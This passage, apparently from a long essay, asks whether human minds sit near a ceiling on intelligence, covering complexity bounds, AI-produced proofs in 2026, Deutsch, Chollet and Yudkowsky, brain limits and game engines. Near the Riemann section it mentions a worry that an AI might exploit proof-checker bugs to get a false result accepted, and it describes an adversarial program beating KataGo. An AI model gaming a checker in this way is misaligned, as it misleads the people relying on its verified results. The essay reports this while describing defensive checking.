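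OpenAI's algorithm brings no practical gain. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the shortest-tour problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT introduces too many variables. The refutation is still a reason to be cautious about ceilings that rest on conjecture, since specialists had built on this one for 27 years.

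P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails. A reader objected that AI might soon do centuries of mathematical work in months, and that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless. Recent history supports the objection. In October, Computational Complexity carried a post titled "Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were".

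There has been progress on an algebraic relative of the question. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that permanents have no comparably fast method built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture on November 23. The number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of n, though the proved minimum is far below the roughly 2^n that the best known method takes. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, and this result raised it to 96. He wouldn't guess when a proof of P ≠ NP itself might come.

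*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents try to resolve P versus NP. Lean, a proof-checking program, tests each claim. After about twenty hours, the agents had 457 verified intermediate results, which in Maier's view did not show whether an answer was closer. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of techniques cannot settle the question, so many small results may not add up to a proof.

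### A proved ceiling

There is an exact limit on how slowly the number of operations in matrix multiplication can grow with matrix size. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected it to reach 2, since the answer alone has n^2 entries. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains how OpenAI settled the question. In October its AI-generated mathematics included a method with exponent 9/4, which several mathematicians soon re-derived. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out one version in full. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, and Lean has checked that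 the exponent is exactly 9/4.

The November proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, mathematicians could use it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. But another theorem sets a minimum on the resources these networks need, and the compression would take them below it.

For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the exponents give these counts:

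| Method or limit | Exponent | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10^12 |
| Strassen, 1969 | about 2.81 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Best known in 2024 | about 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Proved optimum | 2.25 | 10^9 |
| Earlier conjecture | 2 | 10^8 |

The best possible exponent therefore gives about a thousandth of the schoolbook count. By the same crude reckoning, researchers had come within a factor of three of the optimum before AI took over. But the constants matter a great deal in practice, and Maier expects no change to everyday computing. OpenAI's paper also gives a bound with no hidden constant. Any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, so no method can reduce the schoolbook count by more than a factor of 2,000.

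This ceiling applies to any mind, but only for multiplying matrices exactly with a method that works for all matrices. A program can do less work if small errors are acceptable or if most of the entries are known to be zero. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, and designers can also look for networks that need fewer multiplications.

### Is human-level AI itself out of reach?

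Two groups of researchers have argued on mathematical grounds that AI can't even reach human level, in which case it wouldn't matter how far above people any ceiling is. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, with as many examples of human behaviour as she wants, each pairing a situation with an appropriate response. She must find a program, within a size limit, that responds appropriately more often than chance would, if such a program exists. The researchers prove that a fast general method for this task would also solve problems that are as hard as any in NP. If those problems have no fast method, even one that uses random choices, her task has none either. They conclude from this that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

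The proof depends on an unproved assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that most complexity theorists would grant. A more serious objection, made by Michael Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, is that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. Van Rooij and colleagues show that no method works quickly for every possible source of examples, including sources designed to be hard, but human behaviour is only one source. To show that it is among the hard ones, they would need to define "human-like" precisely and consider the built-in biases of particular learning systems, which may suit human behaviour well.

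The same gap between the worst case and the actual case let mathematicians solve the tour of 85,900 stops. The theorem's standard of success is also very low. Systems trained on human text already respond appropriately far more often than chance in a huge range of situations, which suggests that much of human behaviour is not one of the hard sources. Even a sound version of the argument would apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, so it would not directly rule out whole brain emulation.

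In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible. They describe human intelligence as a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. Such a system keeps changing, depends on its surroundings and never settles into a stable pattern that equations could capture. They conclude that nobody can model it mathematically in a way that would run on a computer.

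Landgrebe and Smith's premise has some force against emulating a particular brain, since small errors in a simulation of a chaotic system grow quickly. But an emulation doesn't have to predict what the original brain would have done next. Weather models can't forecast the actual weather a month ahead, yet they can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might diverge from the original and remain just as intelligent. A machine might also reach the same abilities without any model of the brain, and they need to explain why every such approach would fail.

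Landgrebe and Smith argued in a 2019 paper that a machine must master human dialogue to be generally intelligent, and that machine learning can't achieve this. Language models have since made the second claim much harder to believe. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is well short of Landgrebe and Smith's standard of dialogue "in its full generality", but they had expected machines to manage only highly restricted conversations, and these judges could talk about whatever they liked.

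## Are human minds near the ceiling?

Physics and logic seem to allow intelligence far above the human level. People could still be at the top if human thinking is already the best kind. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds roughly this view. He accepts that machines could think faster than people and remember more, but he doesn't think they could understand anything that people can't.

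### Deutsch's argument from universality

Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. A brain can serve as such a computer, and Deutsch (2019) takes all thinking to be computation. He therefore argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. He expects technology to remove those limits for people too.

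Speaking to Patel in *David Deutsch*, Deutsch separated the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that if an AI or an alien had a special circuit, missing from brains, for some concept or feeling, engineers could in principle build a device that computes the same signals and attach it to a brain. This is because such a circuit would only take in signals and send out others.

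The software question is whether some ideas are beyond people however much hardware they add. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's answer from *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that computers can make up for a lack of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Claiming that we lack something else means claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

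The hardware half is hard to dispute for anyone who thinks the brain works by ordinary physics. It also supports the case for AI, since Deutsch argues in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website that universality means AGI must be possible. But it can't show that human minds are at the top. Deutsch told Patel that rewiring an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. If ape hardware is good enough, the program is what separates people from apes. The claim that no program is better in kind than ours therefore rests on the software half, which is a philosophical view about explanation, not a theorem. One commenter on the LessWrong post added that we couldn't easily find out if it were false, because people couldn't think of the ideas they were missing.

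Patel objected that people don't all seem able to explain the same things. He said that 21 to 24 percent of adults in a US literacy survey were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a problem this common must be in the software, meaning culture and interests, and that these people could learn if they wanted to badly enough. Patel then cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait, perhaps in the twins' appearance, might lead both sets of parents to treat them alike.

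Nobody has identified such a trait. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation hosted by Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker described four ways to estimate how much of the difference between people is genetic, including studies of adopted children and of genomes. He said the answer is well above zero for almost every psychological trait, though he agreed that genes might sometimes affect a trait through a person's appearance.

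Even if Deutsch is right about all this, superintelligence would still be possible. If software alone separates a person who can't add up a deposit slip from a founder of quantum computing, then differences in software can be enormous and last a lifetime. A machine with better software than any person has could have a similar advantage over everyone.

### Running a superintelligence by hand

A thought experiment illustrates the universality argument. If a superintelligence is an ordinary computer program, a person could run it with pencil and paper by following its instructions one at a time. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* says that, in this sense, the level of intelligence needed to carry out the instructions is equal in power to any other. The person would be about a quadrillion times slower than the machine, by the post's guess.

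Carlsmith's figure for the human brain gives the same ratio. If the program uses 10^15 operations for each second of thought and the person completes one operation a second, the person needs 32 million years to work through one second of the program's thinking. An hour of it takes 114 billion years, about eight times the age of the universe. Better programming can narrow this gap only so far. Foresight Institute points out that if there were no limit, the person with the pencil could eventually run the superintelligence in real time.

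The person probably also wouldn't understand what the program was thinking. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Many philosophers dispute his conclusion that computers don't understand anything, but few of them think the person in the room learns Chinese. Similarly, a very patient ten-year-old could in principle simulate Einstein's brain on paper without becoming good at physics. So the person's ability to do the same computation as the superintelligence doesn't show that they are equally intelligent.

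Deutsch makes a stronger claim, that people could understand the ideas as well as execute the steps. Even if he is right, a large enough difference in speed would determine which problems a mind can solve in time, although it is only a difference of degree. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person would do a million years of thinking in one year, and our species is only about 300,000 years old. The slower mind fails at any problem it can't finish before a deadline or within its lifetime.

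Finding an idea is also different from understanding it once someone else has found it. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, gives the example of chess, where people can mostly follow AlphaZero's games, even where its style is alien, but can't beat it. If all of science were like chess, Deutsch would be right that nothing is beyond human understanding, but a machine could still make every discovery first. Such a machine would be superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' definition.

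Deutsch answers worries about speed by saying that the same technology will accelerate human thought. Perhaps it will, although nobody knows how to make a brain run a thousand times faster. Either way, he is conceding that today's brains fall far short of what is possible.

### Constraints that machines don't share

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the clearest statement that human ability is not a natural stopping point. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *The Problem* points out that natural selection did not shape brains for science, and that people are far from optimal at basics such as mental arithmetic. Humans are a young species, so evolution has tried few designs for a general intelligence. The size of a baby's head was limited because wider hips would have interfered with walking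 upright. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

The birth canal is the best known of these constraints and probably the weakest. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most growth happens after the head has passed through the pelvis. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the timing of birth depends mainly on how fast the mother can supply energy to the fetus. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips walk and run as efficiently as people with narrower hips. Anatomists still argue about this, and difficult births were dangerous for most of human history, but the pelvis may not be what stopped human brains from growing larger.

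Energy is a better example. The brain is about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. At around the age of five, its share is about two-thirds, and children grow unusually slowly at that age. Our ancestors had to get this energy from food every day, so a bigger brain that helped only a little might not have been worth the extra food. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. MIRI acknowledges that computers are currently much less energy-efficient than brains, but the owners of computers can buy more electricity.

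Evolution has also had little time to improve human intelligence. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over about the last three million years. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and the roughly 200 generations since then are too few for natural selection to adapt the brain to mathematics or programming. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, because we started one almost as soon as we could.

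Deutsch disagrees with MIRI about AI, but his account of prehistory supports MIRI here. He notes that people hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from new ideas, so selection can't have favoured brains for producing them. It favoured brains that were good at copying what their elders knew. If he is right, the human brain evolved mostly for something other than research, and it would be a surprising coincidence if it were close to the best possible design for research.

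These facts suggest that brains might have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to a ceiling on intelligence. They don't show how much more a mind could do without the constraints. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls human ability a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", and "accidental" is well supported. Whether it is also temporary depends on how much ability an AI gains from more hardware or a better design.

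### Brains may be near the limit for neurons

Some researchers think brains are near an optimum. Michel Hofman, a Dutch neuroscientist, argued in 2014 that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". As a brain grows, the wiring between its regions takes up a growing share of its volume, and signals have further to travel. In his model, processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, more than twice the human size, and then declines.

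The journalist Douglas Fox wrote in *Scientific American* in 2011 that evolution could improve a brain by adding neurons, adding connections or making signals faster, but that all of these take space and energy. Faster signals also need thicker nerve fibres. Shrinking the neurons would save space and energy, but thin fibres are unreliable. A nerve fibre carries a signal by opening tiny channels in its membrane, and heat makes some of them open at random. Some fibres in the brain are already about a tenth of a micrometre thick, and in thinner ones a single channel that opens by chance can set off a false signal.

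This is good evidence of a ceiling for brains made of neurons, though perhaps not a very tight one. Hofman's model allows for a much larger brain. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues also found in 2016 that parrots and crows pack neurons more densely than primates do, and that some of these birds have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains.

The argument doesn't apply to other materials. Chips don't use membrane channels, their wires can be much thinner than a tenth of a micrometre, and optical fibres carry signals far faster than nerves do. Chips also have problems with noise, delay and heat, but at different sizes and speeds. In Ord's classification, Hofman and Fox describe a limit of one hardware paradigm. Even if the brain is near the best use of neurons, its methods of learning and reasoning might be far from the best that the same neurons could support.

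### What other brains can tell us

If small increases in brain size produced large gains in ability, a machine with far more hardware than a brain might do very well. Comparisons between species give some support to that premise. Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species on two tasks that require an animal to resist an obvious but wrong move. They reported in 2014 that absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size did. Human brains are also about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have achieved vastly more.

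But size is clearly not enough. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours and has about 257 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a person's. Almost all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is mainly involved in movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Long-finned pilot whales have roughly twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do, but have no technology. How a brain is organised must matter a great deal, and so might hands, language and living on land.

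In a 2017 reply to Chollet's essay against the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of human ancestors' brains that the returns to brain size must have been increasing, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. But brains would also have grown if they had become easier to fuel. Cooking and meat gave our ancestors more energy for less effort, so they could have sustained a larger brain even if it had become no more useful.

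Among living people, brain size is only weakly correlated with IQ. Patel mentioned a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of brain volume in 2015 and got 0.24, and Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019 in more than 13,000 people. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in test scores associated with brain size, about 4 to 9 percent. At a correlation of 0.24, a brain one standard deviation (roughly 10 percent) larger than average goes with about 3.6 extra IQ points. Extending this relationship to a brain ten times as large would be meaningless, because no such people exist and an IQ score only ranks a person among other people.

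People also differ too little to reveal what other designs could do. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *My Childhood Role Model* that Einstein and a "village idiot" have the same brain parts and differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee. He later gave a genetic reason. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, so selection would hardly favour the combination. A complex new ability can therefore spread only if the genes for it become nearly universal one by one, and exceptional people are mostly well-tuned versions of the standard brain.

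Only one living species has developed science. Its larger brain, language, long childhood and accumulated culture all evolved together, so we can't determine from this single case how much each contributed, or what another threefold increase in brain size would do.

### Is the brain the bottleneck at all?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that intelligence exists only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so the brain is not the main limit on a person. Speeding up one part of the system won't help much if the others stay the same. Children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and, in Chollet's estimate, fewer than 5,000 words. If brains were the main limit, he argued, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems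 nobody else could and gain extraordinary power, but they don't. He concluded that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that no single AI could design one better than itself, any more than a single person can.

Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in a reply that MIRI (2017) published. His main objection was that most of the arguments would also rule out the gap between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and the cleverest of them don't build rockets, but this doesn't prove that no primate can reach the Moon. He agreed that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but said this doesn't mean that it needs a lot or that gathering it takes decades. He answered the claim that brains aren't the bottleneck by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't run physical experiments any sooner.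 He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous change.

He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players. Adding more people is a poor substitute for a better mind, at least when they have to coordinate by talking and voting. But the game doesn't show that a lone mind can do without culture, because Kasparov had spent his life studying other people's chess.

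Chollet is right that a brain can't do much without culture. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and left no science. But culture also needs the right kind of brain. From 1947, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, almost like their own child, and she learned to say about four words. Other chimpanzees have since learned more than a hundred signs, but none has come close to the language of an ordinary child. Ability seems to depend on brain and environment together, so a limit on one doesn't by itself determine the limit on ability.

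The evidence on gifted people is also less favorable to Chollet than he suggests. A long-running American study tracks people who did exceptionally well on mathematics tests by age 13. Even within the top 1 percent, those in the highest quarter have earned more doctorates and patents than those in the lowest quarter. Extra ability continues to help people achieve more at the top of the human range, though it has not enabled them to dominate the world.

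Modern AI also starts with much of what Chollet's prehistoric genius lacked, because pretraining exposes it to a large part of written culture. His argument applies better to knowledge that nobody has yet. Deutsch and Pinker agreed in their conversation with Walker that a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments, and Pinker gave clinical trials as an example. This limits how quickly a superintelligence could learn some things, but it could still learn them faster than human scientists, who spend much of their time thinking, reading and writing between experiments.

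### Chollet's later view

Chollet now predicts AGI by about 2030 and is trying to build systems that improve without human involvement, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of a recent interview. In 2017 he argued that bottlenecks would keep any self-improving system to roughly linear progress. Expecting AGI is compatible with that argument, so the interview isn't a retraction, but he has clearly become more interested in self-improvement.

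Chollet still thinks that people are near a ceiling of some kind. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. A ratio like this has an optimum, and Chollet compares approaching it to "making the ball rounder", where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. By Towell's account, Chollet puts human intelligence close to the optimum and thinks people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall, from external tools.

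An example from Yudkowsky's reply, which he used to make a different point, shows what is wrong with the metaphor. Laplace's rule of succession predicts coin flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this chance of being heads:

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule gets close to the right figure within a couple of hundred flips. Even a predictor that knew the figure from the start would have only a small advantage, so the rule has little room to improve on biased coins. But if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated forever, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and never improves, while a person soon predicts every flip. A learner can be almost perfect on one class of problems and very bad at a slightly wider one. People might be in the same position with patterns they can't see.

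Towell thinks that proteins contain such patterns. A protein's shape depends on a great many parts interacting at once, but people can consciously hold only about seven items in mind. A notebook stores the rest but doesn't let anyone consider them all together. AlphaFold predicts the shapes well, which no person could do unaided. This is a real weakness in the claim that tools make up for everything, although Deutsch could reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built.

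Chollet's best evidence is how few examples people need to solve an unfamiliar puzzle. He designed the ARC tests to measure this, and early language models scored below 10 percent on the first version. According to Summify, models trained to reason then did much better on it, and AI agents later saturated the second version. The third version puts an agent into small video games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. This comparison can show whether machines learn as efficiently as people, but not how close people are to the best possible learner.

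## Machine records in games and mathematics

Nobody knows the best possible score on Chollet's puzzles, but for some games mathematicians have worked out what perfect play achieves, so we can see how far short of it people fell. Mathematics has no perfect score, but a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it.

### The Elo scale

Chess ratings use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

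1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 400 rating points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. Over 100 games the stronger player should win by about 91 points to 9, which is odds of ten to one. Every further 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 800 means about 99 points to 1.

### Passing the human level in chess and Go

Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack began playing in human chess tournaments in 1967, with a rating of roughly 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Programs then stayed near champion level for almost a decade. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against programs in 2003. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz by 4 to 2 in 2006, and champions have since stopped playing serious matches against top engines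 on equal terms.

The best chess engines are now rated around 3,650 on computer rating lists, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. Taken literally, that gap means Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games against one of these engines. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings almost entirely by playing each other. Handicap games are more direct evidence. One version of Leela Chess Zero beats many grandmasters at fast chess even when it starts without a knight.

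For decades, Go programs played far worse than good amateurs. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a 29-stone head start and still won. By 2013 the best programs could beat professionals who gave them a four-stone head start. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional on equal terms in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by 4 to 1. Around the start of 2017 a later version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Machines took about a decade to become clearly better than the best chess players, but little more than a year to do the same in Go.

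AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, reached a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's own scale, nearly 1,450 points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It won all 100 games against that version. In 2018 the program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then among the world's best players, after giving him a two-stone head start.

### How far is this from perfect play?

A few games have a known ceiling, and the table compares two of them with chess and Go.

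| Game | Possible positions, roughly | Machines passed the champion | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 1994 | Draw, proved in 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1997 | Draw, proved in 2023 |
| Chess | 5 × 10^44 | 1997 | Unknown, probably a draw |
| Go | 2 × 10^170 | 2016 | Unknown |

In checkers, the best human player was already close to the ceiling. Marion Tinsley rarely made mistakes and lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. When he beat the program Chinook in their 1992 match, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. In their 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook team, later proved with his colleagues that neither side can force a win, so no program can do better than draw against a player who makes no mistakes.

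Othello is also a draw with perfect play, yet the program Logistello beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami in all six games of their 1997 match. People had much more room to improve in Othello than in checkers. Since both games have the same theoretical result, we can't infer from it how close people can get to perfect play, which depends on how hard the right moves are to find.

Top chess engines now seem to be approaching a ceiling. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues reported in 2020 that when AlphaZero played itself, around 88 percent of games were draws with about a second per move, and around 98 percent with a minute per move. The organisers of the main engine championship make programs start from lopsided openings, because otherwise almost every game would be a draw.

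Draws also compress the rating scale. Suppose a perfect player meets a very good engine, wins 4 games in 100 and draws the rest. The perfect player scores 52 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 14 points. An engine could therefore be close to the top of the scale while still making mistakes, and no amount of extra intelligence would raise its rating much against opponents this good.

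The draws do not prove that the engines play perfectly, since engines that play alike may share weaknesses. A system can be far better than every person in ordinary play and still be far from perfect, as happened with KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games, even though human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It won by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that were about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023.

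### Is a linear gain in Elo small?

These gains needed a great deal of computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explains half or more of the improvement in these fields, and that exponential growth in computing brought only roughly linear gains in performance. Since 1990 the computing power used had grown by 38 percent a year in the slowest-growing field, doubling about every two years, and by 145 percent in the fastest, doubling about every nine months.

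Elo ratings rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, as Ord's example of 50 points a year showed. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, an illustrative figure. Each doubling then multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^(60/400), or about 1.41. Four times the computing power doubles the odds, and a hundred times multiplies them by about ten. The odds therefore grow with about the square root of computing power, so returns still diminish, but much less sharply than they appear to on the Elo chart.

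Measuring a rating's growth as a percentage doesn't help either. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 equals going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which it equals going from 2 to 3. He disputes the idea that AI will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such claims need a scale on which relative growth makes sense, and Elo isn't one, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change every percentage without changing any prediction about a game.

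A better yardstick is the range of human ability, which hardly changes. From Mac Hack to Deep Blue, chess programs gained a little over 40 rating points a year on average. That took them from club player to world champion in 30 years, and engines have since gained several hundred more points. Linear progress was slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but it was enough to surpass every human player. Its main weakness is the computing power it needs. If each step requires a doubling, the steps will come further apart once computing power stops growing exponentially, and Thompson, Ge and Manso point out that much of the growth had depended on falling chip prices.

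### Mathematics

Particular mathematics tests have a top score, but mathematicians can't run out of problems the way chess players may run out of better moves. Gödel's theorem implies that no fixed set of axioms settles every problem, and nobody has yet asked most of the questions that have answers.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it, and the hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. Once an AI solves nearly every problem on a test like this, the test is of little use for measuring how good the next system is.

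Open problems don't have this defect, since nobody has the answers in advance. The run of solutions in 2026 began in May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Williams (2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

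A result from July shows that a counterexample can be much harder to find than to check. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a certain measure of how a function built from polynomials stretches space is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function undoes it. A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so a computer can confirm one by direct calculation, but nobody had found one in more than 80 years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a disproof using the company's Claude Fable 5, and several independent mathematicians then verified it.

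In September an OpenAI model answered the prize question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It proved that a smooth flow pushed by a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on a rival proof, and they announced a stronger result in November.

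### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as that result, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. It gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are below a given number. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for their number is off by no more than about 2 × 10^12.

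Alpöge contributed a lot at the start. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, and supplied dozens of steps that astonished him. His timeline begins with an OpenAI result from October 6, so the proof also drew on a rival company's AI.

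Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone. An earlier attempt supports him. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude, asked to resolve the hypothesis, had failed but produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American judged at the time, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Still, that failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do by the end of the year.

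Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers checked it in about a day:

- The statement is the one already in Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had examined beforehand.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
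- Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The duplication was meant to guard against bugs in the proof checkers. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result. This checker also accepted Alpöge's proof.

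### Two proofs with less human help

Marcus's point about guidance applies less well to a later result on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. It asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. On December 2 Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself then reported an outside audit in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), in which three proof checkers accepted the formal version.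 The auditors also confirmed that this version deals with Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in a broader class of spaces.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came two days later. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which has a continuous inverse, but that inverse has no finite slope at zero. To show that a sphere is "exotic", a proof has to rule out every possible smooth match. OpenAI credits its six papers to an unnamed internal model. Lean has checked that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but the check doesn't cover the papers' further result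 that there are infinitely many.

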